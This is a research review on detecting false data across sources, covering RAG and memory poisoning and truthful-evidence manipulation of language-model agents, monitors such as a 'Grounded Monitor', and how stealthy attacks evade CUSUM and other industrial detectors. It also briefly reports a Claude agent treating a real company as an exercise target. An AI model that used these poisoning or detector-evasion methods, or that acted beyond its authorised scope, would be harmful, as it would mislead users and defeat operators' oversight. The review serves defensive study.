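The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) calls for consistency checks between vehicles as a core requirement of such systems. But an honest vehicle can also disagree with the others. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, designed physical objects that a LiDAR detector recognises from some directions and misses from others. When an honest car misses such an object and its neighbours report it, the defence may flag the honest car and ignore its data. This happened in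 up to 88% of scenarios, although no vehicle had sent false data. Losing the honest car's data lowered average precision by up to 6 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues found that a defence sensitive enough to catch small lies is also more likely to blame honest vehicles. They propose that each car mark the areas where its own perception looks doubtful, so that the others ignore those areas when they judge it. This reduced the attack's success by 35% to 100%, depending on the test. However, a dishonest car might mark the area it is lying about as doubtful, which could weaken the check against false data.

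## Can scattered documents mislead an AI agent when no single one looks harmful?

An AI agent, a program in which a language model decides what to do next, mostly has to compare pieces of text, whereas a car that receives data from other vehicles can compare positions in metres. In experiments from 2026, language models often accepted an unproven rumour after reading a series of truthful posts. The evidence is still limited, because few studies measure the effect of each document alone, and most of the models tested were small or old.

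### What an agent combines

AI agents read web pages, files, messages and the results of tools they run, and they may keep notes from earlier sessions. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Taglicht and colleagues, studied agents that had a lasting memory, email accounts, a chat service and a file system. An agent's software puts text from such sources into the model's input, and the model interprets it using what it learned in training.

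Drawing a conclusion from scattered documents resembles sensor fusion. If a company asks an agent whether a supplier is about to go bankrupt, the supplier's finances are the state to be estimated, and the news reports, emails and stored notes are the measurements.

A Kalman filter has a noise variance for each sensor, but a language model has no explicit noise model and no known weight for each source. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) cites research in which models made less use of information in the middle of a long input than at either end, and judged the same text differently when the researchers changed the author's name. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026), Claude 3.5 detected anomalies in fabricated search results and relied on knowledge from its training instead, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 treated the results as authoritative.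 An operator therefore can't calculate in advance how far one false document could shift an agent's conclusion.

An agent reading documents also has no residual to test. A second model can check the documents for contradictions, but its answer is not a number with a known distribution, so the operator can't set a threshold that gives a chosen false alarm rate. A misleading set of documents may also contain no contradictions if every document in it is true.

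### How true reports can support a false conclusion

Suppose the odds that a supplier will fail are 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%. A late delivery is twice as likely from a failing supplier as from a healthy one, so a report of a late delivery raises the odds to 2 to 20, or 9%. Five independent warning signs of the same strength multiply the original odds by 32, which gives 32 to 20, or 62%. An agent that cancels its orders when the probability of failure exceeds 50% would keep them after any one of these reports but cancel them after all five.

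That reasoning is correct if the five reports are a fair sample. If a competitor searched through hundreds of true reports and shared only the five worst, they are much weaker evidence, because almost any large supplier has had five bad days. The calculation also fails if all five reports describe the same late delivery, because they should then count as one report and the probability should stay at 9%. Language models don't necessarily calculate like this, but they can make the same two mistakes. Each report would pass a fact check and have little effect alone, so the set would be an aggregate attack in both senses of "benign".

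Fragments can also combine into a hidden instruction instead of a false belief. Franklin and colleagues call this a *compositional fragment trap*. An attacker splits a harmful command among several sources, and cooperating agents complete it only when they pool what they have read. The paper proposes this category without reporting an experiment and describes the trap as "currently more hypothetical". However, The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* quotes Franklin as writing that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks.

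### Truthful posts and unproven rumours

*Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, early 2026) defined the false-belief version of the problem, in which each piece of evidence is true but together the pieces make a false explanation seem more probable than the correct one. An overlapping team ran the largest test in a follow-up, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026).

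The researchers took 1,090 rumours from six news events discussed on Twitter, such as the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo. For each rumour, a language model selected, reworded and ordered factual material into a short series of posts that hinted at the rumour without presenting it as fact. The posts appeared to come from different accounts. Fourteen models, including the one that wrote the posts, then read them, reported their conclusions, and judged whether the posts supported the rumour.

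Twelve of the fourteen accepted the rumours in more than 65% of runs. In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported his death. The model concluded that he was the first victim, which neither fact establishes.

These rates don't show how far the posts changed the models' beliefs, because Hu and colleagues also count a rumour as accepted if the model already believed it and attributed that belief to the posts. Some rumours were unverified rather than false, so accepting one was unjustified but not always wrong. Some posts also came close to stating the rumour. One rumour was that the gunman in a 2014 shooting in Ottawa had converted to Islam, and the draft for it mentioned reports of a conversion.

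A comparison on the Charlie Hebdo rumours gives better evidence that the selection and arrangement of posts matter. Posts from the full procedure led to acceptance in 77.0% of runs, compared with 26.8% for posts that a model produced from a single prompt. Acceptance was highest for series of intermediate length and declined for longer ones.

### What one post contributes

In a separate test, Hu and colleagues used 223 series of posts, covering 37 rumours, that had already misled a reference model. They measured how much each post influenced six small models when the models read it alone. They then removed the most influential post from each series and, for comparison, removed a random other post instead.

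Removing the strongest post lowered the model's odds of calling the rumour true about 15 times as much, on average, as removing a random one. It changed the verdict from true to false in 15.5% of the series, compared with 4.8% for a random post. In most series, either the remaining posts were enough for the model to still call the rumour true, or it had not called it true before the removal.

Hu and colleagues also inserted the strongest posts into ordinary reporting about the same event. This raised the odds by only about 8%, statistically indistinguishable from no effect. In a linear estimator, an input shifts the result by the same amount whatever the other inputs are. These posts had a large effect in one setting and almost none in another, so they probably interact, as some of the image edits did.

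### Two passages out of ten

Many agents use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the best matches to a language model, which bases its answer on them. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that adds two passages to the collection. The model receives ten passages per question, including those two.

Unlike Hu and colleagues' posts, both planted passages are false, but neither states the false answer. In the paper's example, the question is who won the 2018 football World Cup. One passage says that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic tournament, and the other says that the same team won both competitions. A model that relies on both passages will answer Argentina, although France won.

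The full attack also adds phrases that make the passages look authoritative or tell the model how to connect them. These are closer to hidden instructions than to evidence, so the results without them are more relevant here. The table gives the share of questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered with the attacker's false answer:

| Question set | Passages without added phrases | Same phrases for every question | Phrases adapted to each question |
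|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 42.0% | 50.0% | 88.0% |
| HotpotQA | 66.0% | 65.0% | 90.3% |
| MS-MARCO | 40.0% | 22.0% | 83.3% |

The headline figures of more than 80% come from the last column, where the attacker could try up to 25 versions per question and keep one that worked. Using a fixed set of phrases worked hardly better than using none, although another table in the paper implies higher success rates for the fixed set on MS-MARCO. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and Grok 4 Fast, the plain passages succeeded on 28% to 61% of questions. Two passages that do not contain the answer can therefore mislead a model fairly often, even when most of what it reads is genuine.

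The experiments lack an important control. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack without the added phrases, but their ablation tests don't remove either passage. The Olympic passage alone might sometimes confuse a model into answering "Argentina", and that answer would count as a success for the pair.

They also conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more vulnerable, because these models are better at connecting the two passages. On Natural Questions, the full attack succeeded 88% of the time against Gemini and 46% against the much smaller Llama 2 7B. But these models differ in much more than reasoning. Without the added phrases, Grok 4 Fast, a reasoning model, was misled only slightly more often on average than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hu and colleagues found that asking two small models to reason step by step made them accept more rumours, which fits the conclusion but is weak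 evidence about the strongest current models.

An attacker may need only one document. The fact-checking dataset *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) includes true claims accompanied by several progressively misleading documents. It also includes single documents that caused every RAG system tested to give the wrong verdict, even though people can easily see that these documents are misleading.

### Stored memory

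A note planted in an agent's memory can affect later sessions, much as a false reading carries forward in a Kalman filter. Franklin and colleagues describe *latent memory poisoning*, in which a stored item looks innocent and does harm only when the agent retrieves it in a particular context.

The cited studies show that attackers can plant harmful memories in an AI agent, but they don't show that harmless memories can combine to mislead it. In one study, planted entries activated by a trigger in the user's request succeeded more than 80% of the time. In another, attackers used a series of specially written conversations to put malicious records into an agent's memory without direct access to it. To test for a combined effect, researchers would need to store several mildly slanted notes and compare the agent's conclusion after each one alone with its conclusion after all of them.

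### Asking several models, or comparing the documents

The simplest joint check is to have several models vote. Hu and colleagues had five copies of a model judge each series of posts, and the majority still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. Another model that reviewed the posts and all five reports accepted 58% to 70%.

A majority vote among models helps only if each model is usually right. If five models each have a 70% chance of accepting a rumour and their errors are independent, the majority accepts it 84% of the time. Here the errors were also not independent, because all five copies had read the same posts. Their agreement added no evidence about the event, but a reader who saw only the five reports might take it for confirmation.

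Zhang and colleagues tested their full attack against five existing filters. Against one that looks for passages that contradict each other, the attack still succeeded on 57% to 79% of questions. The Olympic passage and the one linking the two tournaments don't contradict each other, and neither says outright that France lost the World Cup, so the contradiction appears only after the model has combined them.

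Another filter, RAGForensics, is designed to trace a false answer back to the documents responsible. It kept the success rates of three older single-document attacks below 15%, but the two-passage attack still succeeded on 48% to 54% of questions. With RAGDefender, the most effective filter on two of the three question sets, the two-passage attack succeeded on 24% to 42%.

Zhang and colleagues' own defence has the model answer from each document separately and then takes a vote. This prevents the model from connecting the planted passages, and it reduced the attack's success on every question set. But it also prevents the model from combining genuine sources, which is often the reason for using several documents, and it made the model markedly less accurate on genuine questions that depend on more than one.

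### Checking whether the documents support the conclusion

Hu and colleagues tried to detect manipulation statistically by measuring how much the effects of individual posts varied within a series. The effects tended to vary more in misleading series than in ordinary reporting. But in invented worlds where the researchers knew all the facts, a threshold based on short, unconnected fragments also flagged 81% to 100% of the series that gave valid evidence for a true conclusion. Strong evidence and a misleading hint can affect a model in much the same way.

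Their *Grounded Monitor* instead uses a language model to label each post by whether it would prove the claim, only make it plausible, count against it or have no bearing on it. The monitor raises an alarm if the posts strongly promote a claim that none of them proves. It flagged 91.1% of 158 misleading series and only 4.4% of series of ordinary posts in chronological order.

True claims are harder for the monitor to handle. When the researchers built persuasive series of posts for 80 true claims in the same way, the monitor found a post that proved the claim in only 38.8% of the series, so it could raise a false alarm on up to 61%. The monitor doesn't combine posts, so it can't recognise a conclusion that follows from two of them together.

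Four models made better decisions when they received the monitor's warnings and could answer "uncertain". With real names in the posts, the share of correct decisions rose by 11 to 29 percentage points. With invented names, it rose by 6 to 14 points, to between 68% and 77%. Every model scored lower with real names than with invented ones. But the test counted "uncertain" as correct for every rumour, and 158 of the 238 claims were rumours, so a model that accepted no claims would have scored 66%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from greater caution rather than better judgement of the evidence. Hu and colleagues say future tests should separate the two.

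### Recording where a claim came from

Franklin and colleagues suggest filtering sources by credibility, scoring websites by their past behaviour and requiring agents to cite sources that users can check, but they test none of these. Citations would expose an invented fact, but they might not expose a misleading summary of Hu and colleagues' posts, because every cited statement could be true. Counting sources is unreliable too, because one person can run many accounts.

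Hu and colleagues propose that agents also record which connections a source reported and which the agent inferred. A later agent could then see that five summaries rest on the same posts, or that nobody reported the order of the deaths. If someone disproved a connection, the record would show which conclusions to withdraw. This proposal addresses the missing step more directly than a list of sources does, but it is also untested and relies on the model to identify which connections it inferred.

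Such a record might help even when nobody is trying to deceive the agent. Hu and colleagues cite an incident Anthropic reported, in which a Claude agent mistook a real company for part of a security exercise. The company's name resembled that of the fictional target, and its systems were accessible from the exercise network, but neither fact gave the agent permission to attack it.

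## Which checks across sensors and over time catch these attacks?

Unlike the documents an AI agent reads, sensor readings have noise of a known size, so an operator can test many readings together and calculate how often the test will raise a false alarm. These joint checks can greatly slow a drifting attack, but they cannot detect false readings that fit the operator's model exactly. Detecting those requires a sensor the attacker hasn't compromised, outside knowledge, or a secret the attacker doesn't know.

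### A running total of the residuals

The filter in the earlier drifting attack had a gain of 0.2 and compared each residual with a limit of 1.0. An attacker who held the residual at 0.9 could move the estimate by 0.18 per step indefinitely. A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) test keeps a running total S of the residuals r:

S = max(0, previous S + |r| − b)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance b keeps ordinary noise from building up, as in LD³, the lane-marking check against GPS spoofing.

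With b = 0.5 and h = 4, a constant residual of 0.9 adds 0.4 to S at each step and sets off the alarm at step 11, when the estimate is 2.0 units wrong. A constant residual of 0.5 adds nothing to S, so it never sets off the alarm, but it still moves the estimate by 0.10 per step.

The attacker can also let S rise to the threshold h. Over n steps, the residuals can then add up to h + nb without an alarm, so the estimate can move by 0.2(h + nb), or 5.8 units in 50 steps. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues derive an attack that reaches this limit. It starts with one large false reading that raises S to h, then keeps every later residual at exactly b.

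The operator can't lower b below the average size of normal residuals, because the total would then climb even without an attack. If normal residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5, that average is 0.40. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, study a version that adds up squared residuals, scaled by their normal variance. With m sensors, these scaled squares average m, so b has to be larger than m. For a single sensor, that lets an attacker hold the residual at one standard deviation or more indefinitely.

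Keeping the signs of the residuals helps because positive and negative noise cancel out over time, so b can be much smaller. The review by Anand and colleagues lists a two-sided CUSUM that does this by keeping separate totals for positive and negative residuals. The table shows how far an attacker who knows the settings can move the estimate under each of the three tests, all of which give roughly one false alarm in 15,000 steps.

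| Test | Settings | Error after 50 steps | Error after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each residual separately | alarm above 2.0 | 20 | 200 |
| CUSUM of sizes | b = 0.5, h = 4 | 5.8 | 50.8 |
| CUSUM with signs | b = 0.1, h = 9.2 | 2.8 | 11.8 |

The limit for single residuals is twice as high here as before, because a limit of 1.0 gives a false alarm on 4.6% of steps.

CUSUM grew out of a sequential test that Murguia and Ruths trace to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. After each reading, Wald's test updates a total that measures how much better an attack explains the readings than normal noise does. It stops when the total is high enough to declare an attack or low enough to rule one out. For given error rates, it reaches a decision in the shortest average time. But using it requires knowing the distribution of residuals during an attack, which the attacker chooses.

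### What a window can miss

A windowed chi-squared test adds up the squares of the last few residuals. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) explains why this test detects drift poorly. As readings become more frequent, it measures only how strongly the residuals fluctuate, which a steady push does not change. A test based on the full likelihood of the readings also takes the push into account.

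The difference is already large with 50 readings. Suppose the attacker leaves the normal noise in place and adds 0.25 to every residual, which moves the estimate by 0.05 per step. At a false alarm rate of 0.27% per window, the chi-squared test detects the attack about 6% of the time, while a test of the average residual detects it about 70% of the time.

Averaging the squared residuals works better against an attacker who adds random noise, which a plain average would miss. In *Kalman Filter Based Secure State Estimation and Individual Attacked Sensor Detection*, Basiri, Thistle and colleagues compare each sensor's average squared residual with the variance that the Kalman filter predicts, which also shows which sensor is under attack. They report finding almost all the attacked sensors in a simulated 14-bus power grid, even when the injected noise was about as strong as the genuine noise.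 An operator who expects both random noise and attacks that shift the average needs both tests. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025), on water networks, likewise recommends CUSUM for slow deviations and chi-squared for sudden ones.

A longer window makes detection more reliable but slower, as Basiri and colleagues note, and an attacker can always go slower. *GNSS Spoofing Detection in TDD Networks* (2026) tested this on mobile networks whose base stations take their time from navigation satellites. One detector, which checks for steady drift over five minutes, caught more than 95% of attacks that shifted the clock by at least 0.5 nanoseconds per second, with false positives of 0.8% to 0.9%. At 0.1 nanoseconds per second, the shift after five minutes was only 30 nanoseconds, barely above the noise, and the detector caught few attacks. At that rate, an attacker could shift the clock by a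 microsecond in less than three hours. The paper suggests a longer window or a comparison with the station's own oscillator.

### Attackers who pause or alternate

CUSUM works best against uninterrupted attacks. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes an attacker who stops shortly before the total reaches the threshold, waits for it to fall and starts again.

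This is harder against a tracking filter. After ten steps with a residual of 0.9, the estimate is 1.8 units too high. If the attacker then stops abruptly, the first genuine reading produces a residual of about −1.8 and sets off the alarm. To avoid the alarm, the attacker has to let the error shrink gradually, which makes the attack less effective.

A steady attack can also be detected because its residuals all have the same sign. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a test for such patterns. The attacker's best response is to make some residuals as large as the other detector allows and to give the rest the opposite sign but keep them almost zero.

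How much checking the balance of signs reduces the drift depends on the other detector. If that detector limits each residual to 1.0, the attacker can balance the signs by making half the residuals 1.0 and the other half just below zero, which cuts the drift from 0.20 to 0.10 per step. If it is the CUSUM of sizes, a simple count of signs would not reduce the drift in the long run. Each near-zero residual lowers S by 0.5, which allows a residual of 1.0 at the next step, so the estimate still moves by 0.10 per step on average.

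### Comparing sensors with one another

Pooling helped with the ten sensors because small shifts in the same direction added up faster than the noise. Comparing different kinds of sensor can also help because an attacker may control only one kind. A GPS spoofer can make each step of a false route look plausible, but the route will gradually diverge from the readings of the vehicle's motion sensors. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) builds a detector on this divergence, using only the readings available so far.

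This check requires motion data that the spoofer cannot alter and that are accurate enough. Shen and colleagues tried a similar check on recorded drives, but their motion data were not accurate enough.

Sensors of the same kind can also help if the attack affects each of them differently. A spoofer who shifts the position of every drone in a swarm by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged, so comparing those distances doesn't reveal the attack. But satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, while a transmitter on the ground may be close enough for its distance and direction to differ noticeably from drone to drone. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) tests for these differences in the signals' travel times and frequencies.

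In its simulations, with range errors of about 1 metre, three versions of an existing method left between 1.36 and 5.47 square kilometres of the map where an attack could go undetected, while the new test left a single map cell. The evidence the test collects falls with the square of the transmitter's distance, so a spoofer ten times as far away leaves a hundredth as much. A swarm 300 metres across collected about 123 times as much evidence as one 90 metres across.

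### Comparing readings with physics

A physical model can provide another check. In a water tank, the difference between inflow and outflow determines how fast the level rises. If the sensor shows a slower rise, either the sensor is wrong or water is going somewhere else.

*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) applies the same idea to devices that count pedestrians in a city. People who enter a junction must leave it or still be there. If an attacker adds 20 people to the count at one end of a street, the numbers no longer balance, but adding 20 at both ends keeps them balanced because the false counts match a crowd that walks in and out again.

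An attacker with one or two devices could hardly find balanced changes that also moved the estimate. With a third of the devices, they could invent a nearly balanced flow across the whole affected area. The physical check then helped much less, though it still limited the attacker at every level of access tested. The study compared detectors at the same false alarm rate, 1.1%, and included attacks optimised with full knowledge of the detector, which makes its comparisons fairer than most.

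The invented crowd is another case of the a = Hc attack on power grids, and testing residuals over time does not help against such attacks. If the attacker supplies exactly the readings that the model would produce from another possible state, including ordinary noise, any test on a window or running total of residuals is as likely to raise an alarm as it would be if that state were real.

An operator can still detect the attack if an uncompromised sensor's readings conflict with the false state, or if the operator knows which states are likely. An operator who has neither can try to make the correct readings depend on something the attacker doesn't know.

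### Adding a secret signal to the controls

*Physical watermarking* adds small random changes to the commands a controller sends. A genuine sensor will show the system's response to them. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) explains the method with a system that has a single quantity y. In simplified form, it changes by the rule

next y = a·y + u + e + w

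where u is the normal command, e the secret random change and w noise. The operator subtracts a·y, u and e from the next reading. With a genuine sensor, only w is left, and it has nothing to do with e.

Now suppose the attacker replays old readings. These contain the response to an earlier secret change, e′, and earlier noise, w′, so the remainder is w′ + e′ − e, which tends to have the opposite sign from e. Without the watermark, the remainder would be w′ alone, and the replay would look completely normal if the controller bases its command only on the latest reading.

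*On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) points out that a stronger watermark makes a replay easier to detect but also disturbs the system more. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the operator calls the correlation suspicious once it is three standard errors from zero:

| Standard deviation of the watermark | Extra variation in the controlled quantity | Typical time to detect a replay |
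|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 3% | 160 steps |
| 0.05 | 12% | 50 steps |
| 0.10 | 41% | 25 steps |

The watermark reduces performance all the time, even when nobody is attacking, so designers look for the one that gives the best detection for an acceptable loss of performance. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends this calculation to nonlinear systems and adds the watermark without redesigning the existing controller or detector. *DynaMark* (2025), which covers machine tools, adjusts the watermark's strength during operation based on the machine's state and how well detection is working.

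Watermarking should also expose an attacker who simulates the system, as long as they can't see the secret changes. It is much less effective against someone who adds a false offset to genuine readings, because those readings still contain the correct response. If the offset grows by the factor a at each step, it almost cancels out of the operator's calculation. The slow attack on an unstable system, which began with an offset of 0.001, would therefore get past the watermark too. An attacker who can read the commands on their way to the machine and include the right response in the false readings would also get past it.

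### Changing the grid behind the attacker's model

Moving-target defence makes an attacker's model of a power grid outdated. Operators usually do this by changing the *reactance* of some lines, which determines how much power flows for a given difference in voltage angle.

Suppose two parallel lines connect the same two buses, both with a reactance of 1. The flow on each line then equals the angle difference between the buses. An attacker who adds 1 to both flow readings shifts the estimated difference by 1 without changing the residual. If the operator has secretly raised the second line's reactance by 10%, a real change of 1 in the angle difference would raise that line's flow by only 0.91, so the same attack adds a residual of length 0.067.

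Whether the operator notices the attack depends on how noisy the meters are. A residual of 0.067 is very suspicious when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, but with a standard deviation of 0.1, the attack would have to be several times as large to stand out. Moving-target defence therefore does more to limit the size of undetected errors than to prevent errors altogether. A larger change in reactance would lower that limit.

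Changing a line's reactance doesn't protect a bus connected to the grid only by that line. The bus affects only four readings, and the reactance scales its effect on all four by the same factor. An attack on those readings therefore still fits the new grid perfectly, though it shifts the estimated angle by a slightly different amount. This is why the choice of lines matters as much as the size of the change. *Integrating Cybersecurity in Predictive Cost-Benefit Power Scheduling* (2025) measures the protection by sampling 10,000 attacks that fit the old grid and calculating the share that the change makes detectable.

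Operators normally set reactances to keep generation costs or power losses low, so any other setting costs money. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) notes that changes that expose more attacks generally raise operating costs more.

The defence also works only while the new settings stay secret. According to *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026), most existing methods choose one fixed plan for each operating condition. An attacker who knows the method and the current conditions could work out the plan and update their model, so the paper proposes varying the plan. Even then, an attacker who can record enough readings after a change may learn the new relationships, so the operator must change the settings again before that happens.

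### When the attacker knows the detector

A detector that catches most attacks in a fixed set may still miss an attacker who adapts. Urbina and colleagues demonstrated this in 2016 on a room-sized water treatment plant, where a controller kept the water's acidity safe by switching an acid pump on and off. They first tried simple attacks. When false sensor readings kept the pump running, both a single-reading test and a CUSUM test raised the alarm. When the pump kept running despite commands to stop and sent back a false signal that it had stopped, only the CUSUM test raised the alarm. The CUSUM test also detected every random attack they tried.

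Urbina and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, the test and the threshold. By definition, this attacker is never detected, so a detection rate is useless. They instead measured how much damage the attacker could do per minute and compared it with the average time between false alarms. A good detector keeps the damage low without raising many false alarms.

When the detector used a linear model of the plant, the attacker could push the water's pH below 5, acidic enough to damage the filters and pipes, in less than three minutes. The best nonlinear model increased that time to more than five minutes. No model could prevent this given enough time, but a few extra minutes may let an operator notice the attack by other means.

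The second experiment was on a tank that overflowed at 1.1 metres, with a controller that closed the inlet when the sensor showed 0.8. To cause a flood, the attacker had to hide 0.3 metres of water. A single-reading test prevented a flood only with very low thresholds, which caused many false alarms. A CUSUM test prevented one with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms. That average rests on only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation, so the comparison between the two tests is more reliable than the figure.

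A survey of earlier work found that the vast majority of studies tested each reading separately. The studies also did not share a consistent attacker model or measure of success, so their results are hard to compare. Some newer defences, including PoseGuard, which checks data shared between vehicles, have not yet been tested against attackers who adapt to them.

Operators can also reduce the remaining damage by changing the controller along with the detector. *Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems* gives a method for designing the two together, so that undetected attacks can reach fewer states while normal performance stays above a chosen level. Yang, Murguia and colleagues (2023), in *Attack-Resilient Design for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, apply it to cars that drive in a close convoy and exchange data by radio. A false radar reading in one car affects the cars behind it,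 so the design also has to keep errors from growing along the convoy. Yang and colleagues tested it only in simulation. They note that operators with an imprecise model must tolerate larger residuals, which lets larger attacks go undetected.

### When attacks are rare

A detector that runs all day makes so many decisions that even a false alarm rate below 1% produces many false alarms. If the 0.8% to 0.9% in the mobile network study applies to every five-minute window, one base station would produce about 900 false alarms a year. If someone attacks it once a year and the detector catches the attack, about one alarm in 900 is real. A network of a thousand stations would have some 2,400 false alarms a day. Staff who investigate these alarms will probably start to ignore them.

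This is the *base-rate fallacy*, in which people judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare attacks are. Urbina and colleagues prefer to report the average time between false alarms because it shows operators how much work to expect. It also makes detectors easier to compare when they take different lengths of time to decide.

Longer monitoring also makes a false alarm more likely. *OT-DETECT* (2026) gives an upper bound on the probability of any false alarm from a CUSUM test, and stresses that the bound holds only for a finite period. The bound falls very quickly as the threshold h rises.

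Operators who can accept very few false alarms have to set high thresholds, and according to the 2018 study of on-off attacks, this helps the attacker. How much it helps depends on the test. For the CUSUM of sizes in the running example, raising h from 4 to 5 makes false alarms about six times rarer and lets the attacker move the estimate by an extra 0.2 units, but only once. To get the same reduction by checking each residual separately, the operator has to raise the limit from 2.0 to about 2.2, which gives the attacker an extra 0.04 units at every step.

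## Can an estimator stay accurate when some of its inputs are false?

After an alarm, a moving car still needs an accurate estimate of its position. Researchers in *secure state estimation* look for estimators that stay accurate when some sensors send false readings, however large the errors. Without noise, this is possible if the sensors are redundant enough, which always requires more than half of them to be uncompromised.

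### Why each false sensor costs two

Suppose four noiseless thermometers in a room show 20, 20, 24 and 24 °C, and the owner knows that at most two are false. The owner cannot tell from these readings whether the room is at 20 or 24 °C. If a fifth thermometer shows 20, the room must be at 20, because 24 would require three false thermometers.

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) proves a general version of this for linear systems without noise. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) expresses the condition in terms of removing sensors. An estimator can recover the state despite s false sensors if and only if the sensors left after removing any 2s still determine the state.

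To prove this, suppose two different states could both explain the readings, each with at most s false sensors. At most 2s sensors are false under one explanation or the other. The rest are correct under both, so their readings fit both states. But by the condition, the remaining sensors determine the state, so there can't be two.

Suppose the condition fails, so that after removing a certain set of 2s sensors, the rest cannot distinguish two states. An attacker who controls half of that set can make those sensors report what they would show in the wrong state. The operator then sees s sensors supporting each state, while all the others fit both.

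An estimator can combine readings from several moments, so one position sensor can also reveal speed. For a system with n state quantities, Fawzi and colleagues show that using more than n successive rounds of readings never increases the number of false sensors an estimator can tolerate.

Detecting false readings takes less redundancy than correcting them. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) compares this with error-correcting codes, which can also detect more errors than they can correct. Detecting s false sensors requires that the remaining sensors still determine the state after any s are removed, while correcting them requires this after any 2s are removed. With three noiseless thermometers, the owner can detect up to two false readings but correct only one.

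### Redundancy of the right kind

Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems can tolerate false sensors as long as fewer than half are false, so a typical system with nine sensors could tolerate four. But "almost all" refers to systems with arbitrary numbers in their matrices, where every sensor usually responds to every part of the state, and real systems often have much sparser matrices.

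A vehicle with two position sensors and ten speed sensors can't tolerate even one false position sensor. If the two positions differ by a constant 3 metres, the speed readings are consistent with both, so they can't show which one is false. The two drones that Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani tested have a similar problem. Their motion tracking supplies speed and orientation, but they need camera detections to determine their position relative to a landmark. If an attack makes the detector miss the landmark, Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani treat this as a missing measurement, and the position estimate goes uncorrected until detections return.

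The condition is very restrictive in power grids. For a single round of readings, it requires every change in the state to alter more than 2s readings. In the grids that Liu and colleagues studied, a change in the state at a bus at the end of a single line alters only four. An estimator that relies on those readings alone can therefore be sure of correcting at most one false meter, however large the grid is.

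Designers can sometimes change the system instead of adding sensors. Fawzi and colleagues consider a plant whose local controller reads the sensors over protected connections, while a remote supervisor receives the readings over a vulnerable network. Under fairly mild conditions, designers can choose a local control rule that lets the supervisor tolerate false readings as long as they come from fewer than half of the sensors. They can still choose how quickly the plant responds almost freely.

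The same idea applies to nonlinear systems. For these systems, the redundancy condition in *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) requires that the remaining sensors' readings over a fixed number of steps distinguish every pair of states.

### What noise does to the guarantee

Noise makes even uncompromised sensors disagree, so a disagreement doesn't prove that at least one sensor is false, as it would without noise. Mishra and colleagues give an example in which three sensors track one changing quantity and an attacker controls one of them. Their method runs a Kalman filter on a pair of sensors and accepts the pair if the residuals over a long window are about as large as noise alone would make them. If not, it tries another pair. An accepted pair may still include the false sensor, but only if the false readings have hardly increased the error.

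They prove that, over a long enough window, the average squared error is very likely to be almost as low as any method can guarantee. That limit is the error of a filter that uses only the uncompromised sensors when the attacker controls the most useful ones. No method can guarantee a lower error, because the attacker could make the compromised sensors report zero all the time.

This protection makes the estimate less precise even when nobody attacks. If three equally precise thermometers measure a constant temperature, the method always leaves one out, and averaging two instead of three raises the standard error by 22%.

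The long window is another drawback. If one of two sensors has a constant false offset of half a standard deviation of the noise, even a test designed for constant offsets needs about 72 pairs of readings before the average difference reaches three standard errors. For an offset of a tenth of a standard deviation, it needs about 1,800. The smaller offset shifts the average of the two sensors by only a twentieth of a standard deviation, so the attacks that take longest to detect also do the least harm here.

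Basiri and colleagues, who were promoting a competing method, report that an existing tool for finding false sensors found none of them when the injected noise was about as strong as the genuine noise. Missing these sensors does not necessarily make the estimate bad, because injected noise with a mean of zero makes a reading less precise but does not push it in any direction.

A low average error may not be enough for safety, because controllers often rely on a maximum error. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) calls a system *attack-robust* if the bound on its error under attack is no larger than the bound without an attack. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which covers mobile networks, points out that a gradual loss of accuracy can make a safety guarantee fail suddenly. If a robot stays 30 centimetres from a wall because its position error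 is assumed never to exceed that, an error of 31 centimetres can cause a collision.

### Why the search for honest sensors can be slow

The obvious method is to try every set of sensors that might all be accurate. If up to five of 20 sensors are false, there are 15,504 sets of 15 to check. If up to ten of 50 are false, there are about 10 billion sets of 40.

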